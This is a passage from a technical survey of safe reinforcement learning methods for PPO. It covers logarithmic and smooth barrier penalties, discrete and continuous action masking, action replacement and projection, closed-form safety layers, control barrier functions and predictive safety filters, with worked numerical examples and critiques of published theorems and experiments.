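The barrier acts like a multiplier of

1 / (t × remaining allowance)

In the three-action example, the policy settles where this equals 20. With t = 10, the remaining allowance there is 0.005 per choice, so the agent picks B 45% of the time.

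| Sharpness t | Best share of B | Reward per choice | Loss compared with the constrained optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.4995 | 1.999 | 0.001 |

Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is at most m/t, where m is the number of constraints. With one constraint and t = 10, the bound is 0.1, which equals the loss in the example.

A larger t reduces the loss but makes the barrier more abrupt. With t = 10, the effective multiplier rises from 10 to 40 as the share of B goes from 40% to 47.5%. With t = 100, it rises that much between 49% and 49.75%. *CSPO* also notes that increasing t steepens the gradients near the limit. Liu and colleagues found that larger values brought higher reward and higher cost but slower learning. Because reward and cost both rise with t, they could find a suitable value by binary search.

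The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so the barrier works only if the policy starts within the limit. In the three-action example, the uniform policy has a cost of 0.367 per choice and the limit is 0.05, so the barrier would require log(0.05 − 0.367). A designer would need another method to bring the cost below 0.05 before IPO could start. The barrier also cannot be used with a cost limit of zero, because even a perfectly safe policy would require log(0), which is undefined.

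Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and a multiplier method that used the same clipped objective, on tasks including Point Gather, a version of the apples-and-bombs task, and a running task with a speed limit. They ran each experiment ten times. IPO reached higher reward and lower cost than CPO, although CPO learned faster. When they loosened the limit in Point Gather to one bomb per episode, CPO's average rose to about 1 while IPO's fell to about 0.25, and both received almost as much reward as their unconstrained versions. A barrier can therefore keep reducing the cost after the policy has met the limit.

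The main Point Gather experiment had a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode, but an untrained policy hit about 0.8. The starting policy was therefore outside the region where the barrier is defined, and the published algorithm has no step for this case. The good results show that an implementation can handle such a start, but the proof doesn't cover it.

### A reward for staying below the limit

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose IP3O, which replaces P3O's hinge with a smooth curve. If x is the estimated excess cost, the penalty is η times

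- x, when x is zero or more
- α(e^(x/α) − 1), when x is negative

Below the limit, the penalty becomes a small bonus that grows as the policy moves further from the limit but never exceeds ηα. Because the bonus levels off, the agent gains little from becoming extremely cautious. Hazra and colleagues say that earlier penalty methods act only after a violation, which is true of P3O but not of IPO.

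The IP3O paper states a theorem that IP3O has the same solutions as the constrained problem when η is at least as large as the multiplier, but the three-action example is a counterexample. With η = 25 and α = 0.1, IP3O's best policy picks B only about 28% of the time and earns 1.55 per choice instead of 2. Just below the limit, the bonus for reducing cost is up to 25 per unit, more than the 20 that the agent gains from taking the risk, so the agent stops short of the limit. With α = 0.01, the best policy picks B about 48% of the time.

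The error is in the part of the proof for policies below the limit, which relies on an inequality that can fail there. According to the paper's supplement, the incentive limits the achievable reward. A separate theorem bounds IP3O's total error, and the bound includes the term ηα|log h| for each constraint, where h sets a cut-off below which the bonus stops changing. The experiments used no cut-off, which corresponds to h = 0 and makes the bound infinite.

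The experiments covered three groups of simulated tasks, all with a cost limit of 25. The baselines were ordinary PPO, P3O, IPO and six other constrained methods, including CPO, FOCOPS and PPO with standard and PID multipliers. Each run lasted 2.5 million steps, and η was 20 throughout.

| Tasks | α | Reported result for IP3O |
|---|---|---|
| Four robots running under a speed limit | 0.5 | Lowest violations overall |
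| Navigation to goals and buttons | 0.1 | Violations slightly above the best method |
| Circling and reaching tasks | 1.0 | Lowest violations overall, with slightly less reward |

Hazra and colleagues present the rewards and costs in graphs, without exact figures. On the running tasks, IPO and P3O earned less reward than IP3O, which they attribute to the sharp change in gradient near the limit. On the navigation tasks, IPO earned more reward but failed to meet the limit.

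On two running tasks, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 added little safety. IP3O therefore requires a search for α instead of a multiplier, and the experiments used a different α for each group of tasks.

### A barrier that continues past the limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, keep the logarithmic barrier but replace it with a straight line close to the limit. With x again as the excess cost, the penalty is

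- −(1/τ) log(−x), when x is at most −1/τ²
- τx − (1/τ) log(1/τ²) + 1/τ, otherwise

The two formulas have the same value and slope where they meet, so the penalty has no sudden jump. It is also defined for a policy that starts over the limit, which removes IPO's main practical problem.

However, the penalty can no longer stop every violation, because its slope never exceeds τ. With τ = 25 in the three-action example, the best policy picks B 48% of the time. With τ = 15, it always picks B, because each unit of cost brings 20 in reward and at most 15 in penalty. The extended barrier therefore needs a large enough τ, just as P3O needs a large enough penalty coefficient, while IPO's original barrier keeps the policy within the limit at any positive t.

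Yang and colleagues also add a bonus that takes effect near the limit and favours the samples that matter most for the constraint, but only when the policy is moving towards lower cost. Their method updates the policy with a trust-region step like TRPO's instead of PPO's clipped update, so the results are only indirect evidence about PPO.

They tested the method on four robots with speed limits, using six seeds. They set each cost limit at half the cost an unconstrained TRPO agent incurred. The table compares the method with TRPO-Lagrangian and EPO, a version of PPO with a penalty for exceeding the limit.

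| Robot | Cost limit | Preemptive penalty: reward / cost | EPO: reward / cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,342 / 240 | 1,120 / 219 | 1,307 / 260 |
| Walker2d | 333 | 3,573 / 313 | 2,673 / 319 | 2,786 / 296 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,752 / 448 | 2,976 / 442 | 3,444 / 467 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,747 / 432 | 2,680 / 429 | 3,303 / 515 |

The preemptive penalty met all four limits and earned the most reward. Its advantage was smaller on two circling tasks. With a simple point robot, it scored 49.5 at a cost of 88.7, while FOCOPS scored 47.0 at a cost of 88.5. When Yang and colleagues tested the trained speed-limit agents with ten new random seeds, the average cost slightly exceeded the limit for Hopper (252.5) and Ant (465.9). They did not compare the method with IPO or P3O, so the experiments do not show whether the extended barrier improves on either.

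### How far the guarantees reach

All of these penalties depend on an estimate of the policy's cost, which can be misleading in any given batch. Suppose the agent in the three-action example picks B 55% of the time, which puts its true cost 10% over the limit. In about 16% of batches of 2,048 steps, the measured cost would still be below the limit, so P3O's hinge would apply no penalty at the start of the update. IPO's best policy for t = 10 is safe, but about one batch in seven would have a measured cost over the limit, which would leave the barrier undefined.

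Rare catastrophes make the estimates much worse. When B causes a catastrophe only once in 10,000 choices, most batches contain none, and P3O then applies no penalty. If the limit is half that rate, a batch with a single catastrophe has a measured cost nearly ten times the limit, so the penalty jumps from zero to a large correction. The exactness theorem applies to the true expected cost and does not address this problem.

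Even perfect measurements of the old policy would leave another source of error. The theorem for P3O concerns the states that the new policy will visit, but the algorithm has only the states that the old policy visited. A small change in steering may take a car onto a road that appears nowhere in the batch. Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error in the objective by

(1 + κm) × γA√(2δ) / (1 − γ)

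where m is the number of constraints, δ is the average KL divergence between the two policies, and A is the largest average advantage, for reward or cost, of the new policy's actions in any state. Their experiments used κ = 20, γ = 0.99 and a maximum δ of 0.01. With one constraint, these settings allow an error of about 294 times A, although the reward gain that the update predicts cannot exceed A. Lowering δ to 0.0001 still leaves a factor of about 29. The formula correctly shows that larger penalties and larger policy changes increase the possible error, but it is far too loose to certify an update as safe.

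With IPO's barrier, the loss of reward is at most m/t, assuming that the best policy is strictly within the limit. Yang and colleagues prove a similar bound for the preemptive penalty, m/τ plus an allowance for the bonus. Their proof includes the case where the policy is over the limit, so a small loss of reward does not imply that the policy is safe.

They also claim that their method's total violation is lower than that of any Lagrangian method, for any starting policy, by a margin that grows without bound. This cannot be true in general, because a Lagrangian method that never exceeds the limit has a total violation of zero, and no method can have a negative total. In the proof, they infer lower costs by comparing two lower bounds on improvement, which does not establish how the actual costs compare.

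No penalty in the objective can prevent the roughly 750 catastrophes in the first batch of the three-action example, because PPO collects that batch before the first update. Yang and colleagues' total excludes this batch because it counts only from the first updated policy onward. Catastrophes can also occur in the next few batches. P3O can start from an unsafe policy, but PPO's clip can still slow the policy's shift away from action C. IPO could avoid these catastrophes only if the designer supplied a starting policy that already met the limit.

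## Masking unsafe actions before the policy chooses

A mask removes forbidden actions before the policy samples, so it can prevent catastrophes in PPO's first batch, which no penalty can do. If a mask forbids B and C in the three-action example, the agent picks A from the first step and never causes a catastrophe. If the designer knows only that C is dangerous and masks C alone, an untrained policy splits its choices between A and B and causes about 102 catastrophes in a batch of 2,048 steps, compared with about 750 without a mask. As PPO learns to prefer B, the number rises towards 205 per batch.

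### How a discrete mask works

When the actions form a list, the policy network outputs a score, called a logit, for each one. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(aᵢ | s) = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

where lᵢ is the score of action i. Before this step, the mask replaces the score of every forbidden action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000. The exponential of that number is practically zero, so the allowed actions share all the probability, in the same proportions as before. PPO then samples as usual.

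*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that have equal scores and a reward of 1 whatever the agent does. The agent happens to pick action 1.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, no mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
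| Probability, action 3 masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient, action 3 masked | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The chosen action's gradient is 1 minus its probability, and every other action's gradient is the negative of its own probability. The masked action's gradient is zero, so the update does not change its score.

Huang and Ontañón prove that the gradient computed with the mask is still a proper policy gradient, even though something outside the network has changed the probabilities. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are a differentiable function of the network's parameters, which is all that the policy gradient theorem, the standard result behind methods like PPO, requires. The proof applies to the masked policy, not to the policy that remains if someone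 removes the mask.

### Sampling with the mask but updating without it

PPO calculates an action's probability when it collects the batch and again at every gradient step. Both calculations need the mask. Applying the mask only when sampling is an easy mistake, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking.

In the four-action example, masked sampling picks action 1 with probability 0.33. If the update compares this with the unmasked probability of 0.25, the probability ratio is 0.75 instead of 1 before the network has changed. This is below the usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, so samples with negative advantages have no gradient, and PPO would learn only from those with positive advantages. The measured KL divergence would start at log(0.33/0.25) ≈ 0.29, far above a typical target of 0.01.

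The error grows with the number of forbidden actions. With 2 allowed actions out of 576, the ratio would start at about 0.0035 and the KL divergence at about 5.7. Using unmasked probabilities in both the numerator and denominator makes the ratio start at 1, but the update still has to shift nearly all the probability from 574 forbidden actions to 2 allowed ones. A correct mask already gives the forbidden actions zero probability, so the update doesn't have to make this shift.

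In Huang and Ontañón's experiments, naive masking produced a much higher KL divergence than any other method. They warn that such drastic policy changes could hurt performance on harder tasks. The entropy bonus must also be computed from the masked probabilities, because otherwise it rewards the network for keeping some probability on forbidden actions.

### Masks compared with penalties

Huang and Ontañón trained PPO agents on μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned 1 point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. Episodes lasted up to 200 steps and training lasted 500,000, with four seeds per setting.

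Each action had eight components, such as which unit to command, what it should do and in which direction. The mask covered only the unit to command and the unit to attack, so the agent could still choose an impossible direction. The agent usually had two units it could command, so a random choice of square picked a valid unit 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only about 0.35% on a 24×24 map.

The alternative to masking was a penalty for each invalid action. The table shows the average return at the end of training.

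| Method | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Naive mask | 59.6 | 40 | 40 | 38.5 |
| No mask, no penalty | 30.3 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

A small penalty worked as well as the mask on the smallest map, but no penalty produced a score above 1 on the larger maps. On the 10×10 map, agents trained with a penalty of 1 almost never selected an invalid unit by the end of training, but they earned no reward. They avoided the penalty without doing the task, like the driving agents that stayed still in the section on fixed penalties.

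Masked agents earned their first reward after 250 to 400 steps on every map, while agents with penalties needed between about 8,000 and 17,000 steps on the 10×10 map. Masked agents still took longer to solve the task on larger maps. Huang and Ontañón report that solving it took roughly 12% of training on all maps, but their detailed results show a rise from 8.7% on the smallest map to 18.4% on the largest, a modest increase given that the largest has 36 times as many squares.

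Naive masking did best on the 4×4 map, where the agent learned to cross the map for extra resources. On the 24×24 map, the agent needed 49% of training to solve the task.

An invalid action in this game only wasted a turn. The experiment is therefore evidence that masks speed up learning when most actions are useless, but it isn't evidence that they prevent catastrophes.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation for the slow learning without a mask. When an action is invalid in the states an agent has visited, each update makes the action less likely. All states share one network, so the action also becomes less likely in states the agent has not reached yet, including those where it is essential. For a simplified network with fixed features, they prove that when the action first becomes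 valid, its probability is at most

e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the suppression that has built up during training. With 43 actions and K = 5, the limit is 0.016%, compared with 2.3% for an untrained policy.

The main test was Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. One of them, descending to the next floor, works only on a staircase. Without a mask, the probability of descending when on a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million steps, while with a mask it stayed at about 50% or more. The unmasked agents eventually recovered, and with the strongest network design their final return was 43.9, compared with 45.6 with the mask.

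A safety penalty could also discourage an action in states where the agent needs it. Emergency braking is a bad idea at almost every moment on a motorway, so an agent penalized for it may have nearly stopped doing it before it first needs to. A mask that forbids emergency braking only where it is dangerous avoids this.

### Removing the mask after training

A policy can act safely during masked training and still be dangerous without the mask. Suppose a mask forbids B and C throughout training in the three-action example. A is the only choice, so its probability is always 1, the gradient of its score is 1 − 1 = 0, and the network never changes. Without the mask, the trained policy picks each action a third of the time, as it did before training.

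If the mask forbids only action C, training changes the network's scores for A and B but not for C. By the time the masked policy picks B 99% of the time, B's score has risen by about 2.3 and A's has fallen by the same amount. If the mask were removed at that point, the policy would pick C about 9% of the time.

Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask, then tested them without it. The average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the 4×4 map, 25.9 on the 10×10 map and about 17 on the two largest. On the three larger maps, the agents still did far better than those trained with penalties, so they had learned something about which units were valid. But they relied heavily on the mask. Without it, they selected an invalid unit an average of 64 times per episode of up to 200 steps on the smallest map, and 165 times on the 16×16 map. If invalid actions were catastrophic, even the agents that kept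 most of their reward would have been unusable.

Zabounidis and colleagues report a steeper fall. Their masked agents scored 45.6 on Craftax with the true mask and −0.9 with a predicted one. However, these agents had never trained a predictor, so the result does not show how they would behave with no mask. Before masking, the network gave descending a probability of roughly 30% to 50% in states where it was impossible, which is a more direct sign that the agents depended on the mask.

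To fix this, they also train the policy network to predict the mask. Extra outputs, trained against the true mask, estimate whether each action is valid, and the loss gives more weight to mistakes that would change the policy's behaviour. These agents scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the predicted one, about the same as agents trained without a mask.

Predictors reached 99% accuracy whether or not the agent trained with a mask. Masked training is safer because the agent does not have to take forbidden actions while the predictor learns. But 99% accuracy is too low where a single mistake can be catastrophic. The Craftax mask also blocked moves into lava, and a predictor with that error rate could occasionally allow one. The weighting adds to this risk because it gives little weight to dangerous actions that the policy rarely chooses.

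*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), which concerns factory scheduling, teaches the policy itself to avoid forbidden actions. It adds a term to PPO's loss:

L_inv = λ_inv × Σ π(a | s), summed over the invalid actions

where λ_inv sets the strength of the term. In the four-action example with λ_inv = 1, a gradient step on this term changes the scores in proportion to −0.19 for action 3 and +0.06 for each of the others. The policy learns that action 3 is off limits without ever trying it, because the mask itself supplies the lesson.

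A masked policy never proposes a forbidden action, so there are no interventions to count. The total probability that the unmasked network gives to forbidden actions is a useful substitute for the intervention rate, because it shows how much the policy still depends on the mask.

### Masks for continuous actions

A steering angle or a motor torque can take infinitely many values, so there is no list of scores to mask. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski et al., 2024) develops three masks for such actions. All three require the set of allowed actions in the current state to be known and convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two allowed actions is also allowed.

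The ray mask shrinks the full range of actions to fit inside the safe set. It takes the line from the safe set's centre c through the sampled action a, and calculates

a_safe = c + (d_safe / d_all) × (a − c)

where d_safe and d_all are the distances from c, along that line, to the edge of the safe set and the edge of the full range. Suppose steering commands run from −1 to 1 and only those from −0.2 to 0.6 are safe, so c = 0.2. A command of 0.8 becomes 0.2 + (0.4/0.8) × 0.6 = 0.5. The mask also changes commands that were already safe, turning 0.5 into 0.35.

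The ray mask maps each original action to exactly one safe action, so the policy gradient uses ∇ log π(a | s) for the original action, as in ordinary PPO. The mask multiplies the probability density by a factor that does not depend on the network's parameters, so the factor cancels in the probability ratio. An engineer can therefore put the mask in the environment's code and leave PPO unchanged.

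The generator mask works when the safe set is a zonotope, a shape that consists of a centre plus every combination of positions along several line segments. For example, three segments in a plane can produce a hexagon. The policy chooses a position between −1 and 1 on each segment, and the mask converts these positions, β, into an action:

a_safe = c + Gβ

The columns of the matrix G are the segments. In the steering example, G is 0.4, so β = 0.75 gives a command of 0.5. The policy can choose only safe actions.

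If G is invertible, the gradient is again the ordinary one. With more segments than action dimensions, different values of β can produce the same action, and PPO has to work with the distribution of the final action. For a normal policy with mean μ and covariance Σ, that distribution has mean c + Gμ and covariance GΣGᵀ. The gradient for the mean is

Gᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(a_safe − c − Gμ)

The distributional mask is the closest to discrete masking. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the safe set and scales up the rest, which gives the gradient

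∇ log π(a | s) − ∇ log Z

where Z is the probability that the original policy would pick a safe action. The last term is hard to calculate in several dimensions, so Stolz and colleagues treated Z as a constant and dropped it. This amounts to naive masking, since the agent samples from the masked policy but updates with unmasked probabilities.

Omitting the last term can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the policy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and only actions between 1 and 2 are safe. The masked policy's average action is then about 1.38. If the agent picks 1.2 and does well, the full gradient with respect to the mean is 1.2 − 1.38 = −0.18, so the mean should move down. Without the last term, the gradient is +1.2 and the mean moves up.

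In a follow-up study, *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) estimated Z by approximating the safe set with a box, for which exact formulas exist. They ran PPO ten times per setting on two obstacle-avoidance tasks and a task with a simulated four-rotor drone. On the obstacle tasks, agents struggled or failed to learn with the shortcut, and did best when the box enclosed the whole safe set. On the drone task, the exact calculation for box-shaped safe sets earned the highest return, but for many-sided safe sets the shortcut did slightly better than the box approximations.

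### Results on four control tasks

In their 2024 study, Stolz and colleagues compared the three masks on four tasks with plain PPO and with replacement, which swaps an action outside the allowed set for a random one inside it. In the Seeker task, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and in the two quadrotor tasks, a drone has to hold its position. The fourth task, Walker2D, uses the two-legged walker from earlier sections, with a limit on the total power to its joints. The researchers trained ten agents per method and tuned the settings separately for each.

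| | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions allowed | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| Plain PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | – |

All the masks beat plain PPO on average. Their advantage over replacement was large on Seeker and Walker2D but negligible on the quadrotor tasks, where keeping actions inside the safe set seems to have provided most of the benefit. Results varied widely between runs on Walker2D, with a standard deviation of 993 for the ray mask.

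Plain PPO hardly ever got to walk in Walker2D, because exceeding the power limit ended the episode and more than 92% of possible actions exceeded it. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, plain PPO scored 2,178, slightly more than the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its actions were within the limit. An agent that learns without a mask can depend almost completely on actions that the mask would forbid.

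The masks also took more computing time, mostly to work out the safe set. On Seeker, training took 15 to 36 times as long as plain PPO. On Walker2D, where the allowed set never changes, the generator mask took 1.6 times as long and the ray mask 2.7 times. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long because of how it samples actions, so the study left it out.

### When the safe set can be computed

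In Seeker, the safe set is simple to compute because an action directly changes the agent's position. If the boundary is at 10 and the agent is at 9.6, any move of up to 0.4 towards the boundary is safe. To avoid the obstacle, the program draws a straight line that just touches it and forbids every move across that line. This rules out some harmless moves but keeps the safe set convex.

A vehicle with momentum has to be checked further ahead, since it may be clear of a wall at the next step but moving too fast to stop. For the quadrotors, Stolz and colleagues started with a region of states in which the drone always has some action that keeps it inside the region, despite any disturbance within assumed bounds. An action is safe if every state it could lead to at the next step is in this region. They approximated the drone's motion as linear and allowed for the approximation error, which makes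 finding a large set of safe actions a convex optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently at each step.

This calculation needs a model of how the system moves, a bound on disturbances and a suitable set of safe states. The tests used simulators with known equations, and Stolz and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining the safe set can be a major challenge in practice. A later section covers other sources of information for action blocking.

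The region also guarantees that the mask never forbids every action. If a discrete mask did, all actions would get the same large negative score, softmax would make them equally likely, and the agent would pick a forbidden action at random. A designer therefore needs to provide a fallback action or prove that some action is always allowed.

The shape of the safe set can also be a problem. A car heading for an obstacle may be able to steer left or right but not straight ahead, which leaves two safe ranges with a gap between them. The action at the centre of the combined range would then cause a collision. According to *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the ray mask requires every straight line from the centre to a safe action to stay inside the safe set, and the set may not be convex unless the model of motion is linear. The 2025 follow-up to the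 original masks gives formulas for separate ranges but does not test them in its experiments.

### Masks in dangerous environments

Some recent PPO studies mask actions that can do harm. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, simulated a robot that receives commands from a person and can comply, refuse, ask for clarification or suggest an alternative. In one version of PPO, a mask blocked the robot from complying when the risk of a safety violation was high, which eliminated unsafe compliance. PPO-Lagrangian also reduced unsafe compliance, but the robot became overcautious and completed less of its work.

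A mask in this simulation would have to rely on the robot's noisy estimate of the risk. If the mask forbids compliance when the estimate is above 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, it would allow about 16% of commands whose true risk is 0.7. Asking for clarification halves the noise in the simulation, which would cut this to about 2%.

A mask that blocks invalid actions may not prevent the main hazard. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) used masked PPO to run a simulated power grid with five substations. The mask blocked illegal moves, such as reconnecting a line under maintenance, but a legal move could still lead to a blackout. The mask also treated each part of the grid separately, so it could not block a harmful combination of individually legal moves.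 With one way of representing the grid, agents needed an average of 500,000 to 780,000 training steps, depending on the scenario, to learn to keep the grid running reliably for a simulated week. When an opponent disabled power lines during training, they needed only 100,000 to 130,000.

If nobody can list the dangerous actions in advance, a learned predictor can estimate which ones to block. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, a PPO agent chose between multi-step behaviours on a map with a military zone and a school to avoid during school hours. Violations were close to zero when the predictor was trained beforehand. A predictor that learned during the task reduced total violations by 87% compared with no blocking, but the agent still committed some while the predictor was learning.

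Masks work poorly for actions that are only sometimes harmful. Carer and Abdin (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO to choose camera positions for a spacecraft that inspects a satellite. A mask removes positions that the spacecraft cannot reach with a single engine burn within its limits. Collision risk is harder to mask because of small errors in navigation and thrust. On one planned path that grazes the edge of the no-go zone around the satellite, these errors carry the spacecraft into the zone with probability 0.62. A yes-or-no rule based on the planned path can give the same result for this path as for one with a much smaller risk.

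Carer and Abdin therefore handle the collision risk with a PID-controlled multiplier. In simulation, the trained policy met incursion-rate limits ranging from 1% to 20%. At similar coverage of the satellite's surface, its violation rate was less than half that of a planner with a fixed safety margin.

The designer faces the same choice with action B in the three-action example. A designer who accepts a limit of 0.5 could mask C and use a constrained method to control how often the agent picks B. If even one catastrophe is unacceptable, the mask has to cover B as well.

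## Replacing or correcting unsafe actions after the policy chooses

Masking happens before the policy samples an action, while replacement and projection happen afterwards. The policy samples as usual, a safety check examines the action, and the blocker changes it if it fails. In the three-action example, a blocker that replaces B and C with A would change about 1,365 of the 2,048 actions in the first batch and prevent every catastrophe. The simplest versions check only the action that the policy chose, so they do not need the whole set of safe actions. But PPO then has to learn from steps where the action carried out was not the one the policy sampled.

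### Replacement

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define replacement with a safety function φ and a replacement function ψ:

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

The safety function returns 1 only for actions it can verify as safe. It may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

The replacement function usually either picks a random action from the verified safe set, which requires computing that set, or calls a failsafe controller, a conventional program that always has a safe action ready, such as full braking. A failsafe controller supplies a single action, so it is often the only option when decisions must be fast.

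Some designs stay closer to the policy's choice. The survey describes a method by Alshiekh and colleagues in which the agent ranks several actions and the blocker carries out the highest-ranked safe one. Shao and colleagues' method checks random actions near the unsafe one, uses the closest one that passes, and switches to a failsafe controller if none does.

As with masks, every version works only if a safe action is available. The system must therefore start in a state from which it can stay safe, and the check must accept an action only if it leads to another such state.

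### Projection

Projection picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one:

executed action = the action â that minimises distance(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

This suits continuous actions, where distance has an obvious meaning. It is harder to apply to a list of unrelated actions, since neither A nor B in the three-action example is nearer to C.

Projection and random replacement lead to very different exploration. In the steering example from the section on masks, only commands from −0.2 to 0.6 are safe. An untrained policy with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 proposes commands below −0.2 about 42% of the time and above 0.6 about 27% of the time. Projection moves these commands to the nearest limit, so the car steers at exactly −0.2 or 0.6 on about 70% of its steps. Random replacement spreads the same proposals evenly across the safe range.

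Krasowski and colleagues found that an action projected to the edge of the safe set often left few safe actions at the next step, and that after several unsafe proposals in a row the safe set could become very small. Small numerical errors could also make the optimisation problem unsolvable, so their program needed a backup. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the safe set instead.

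### A closed-form safety layer

Projection normally means solving an optimisation problem at every step. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, reduced it to a few lines of arithmetic. Their method tracks a safety signal, a measured quantity such as a temperature that must stay below a limit C. It assumes that the next value of the signal depends linearly on the action:

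next signal ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

Here c(s) is the current signal and g(s) is its sensitivity to each component of the action. A small neural network, trained in advance, predicts g(s) from the state. The nearest action that keeps the predicted signal within the limit is

a* = a − λ g(s), where λ = max(0, g(s) · a + c(s) − C) / (g(s) · g(s))

Suppose the signal is 0.8, the limit is 1, the sensitivity is (0.3, 0.4) and the policy proposes (1, 1).

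1. The predicted next signal is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.5, which is 0.5 over the limit.
2. The squared length of the sensitivity is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so λ = 0.5 / 0.25 = 2.
3. The corrected action is (1, 1) − 2 × (0.3, 0.4) = (0.4, 0.2).

The predicted signal is now 0.8 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 1, which is the limit. If the proposal had been safe, λ would have been 0 and the action would not have changed. This λ is a Lagrange multiplier that the program recalculates for each action, while the multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian is a training setting that changes slowly.

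The formula assumes that an action will break at most one limit at a time. Suppose a robot near a corner must keep the first component of its action at or below 0.4 and the second at or below 0.2. If the policy proposes (1, 1), the two multipliers are 0.6 and 0.8. The formula applies only the larger one and returns (1, 0.2), which still breaks the first limit. When an action may break several limits at once, a designer can use a general solver or combine the limits into one signal.

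Dalal and colleagues tested the layer with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm whose network outputs an action directly rather than action probabilities. In two tasks the agent moved a ball towards a target inside a bounded region, and in two it steered a spaceship between walls. Agents with the layer never broke a limit during training, across ten seeds per task. When DDPG used a penalty near the walls instead of the layer, it broke the limits in a substantial share of episodes at all six penalty margins tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls and starting again.

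That count of zero excludes the sensitivity network's training, which used 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Those episodes ended whenever the object crossed a limit. On a real machine, the same data would have to come from existing logs or from trials with a reliable backup controller.

The layer also predicts only one step ahead, so its corrections come too late for a spaceship with momentum. In the experiments, corrections therefore started early, 0.05 units from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide. A margin also absorbs some prediction error. If the true sensitivity in the worked example were 20% higher than predicted, the corrected action would take the signal to 1.04. Because the layer's model is learned, Krasowski and colleagues class the method as making safety likely rather than certain.

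### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a way to look further ahead without planning a whole route. The designer finds a function h(s) that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region, and then allows only actions for which

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The system may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall, the action sets its speed, and α is 0.5 per second. At 2 metres the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and at 0.2 metres at up to 0.1. If the policy proposes 3 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, projection reduces it to 1.

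If the action sets a braking force instead of a speed, h also has to account for momentum. One suitable h is the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop.

For many physical systems, the action has a linear effect on the rate of change, so projection becomes a quadratic programme, which computers can solve quickly. Finding h is harder, especially when obstacles move. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Cheng and colleagues that also trains a network to predict the correction. The method applies the predicted correction first, and the resulting action is often already safe and needs no further optimisation.

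### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead. It searches for sequences of actions that keep the system within every limit and end in a state where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. Among these, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposed action. It carries out only that first action, then plans again.

Suppose a car is 20 metres from an obstacle, travelling at 10 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The policy proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for the next second. The car would cover 11 metres in that second and then need 14.4 metres to stop, for a total of 25.4 metres. If it holds its speed instead, it covers 10 metres and needs another 10 to stop, which is exactly the space available. The filter therefore changes the acceleration from 2 to 0.

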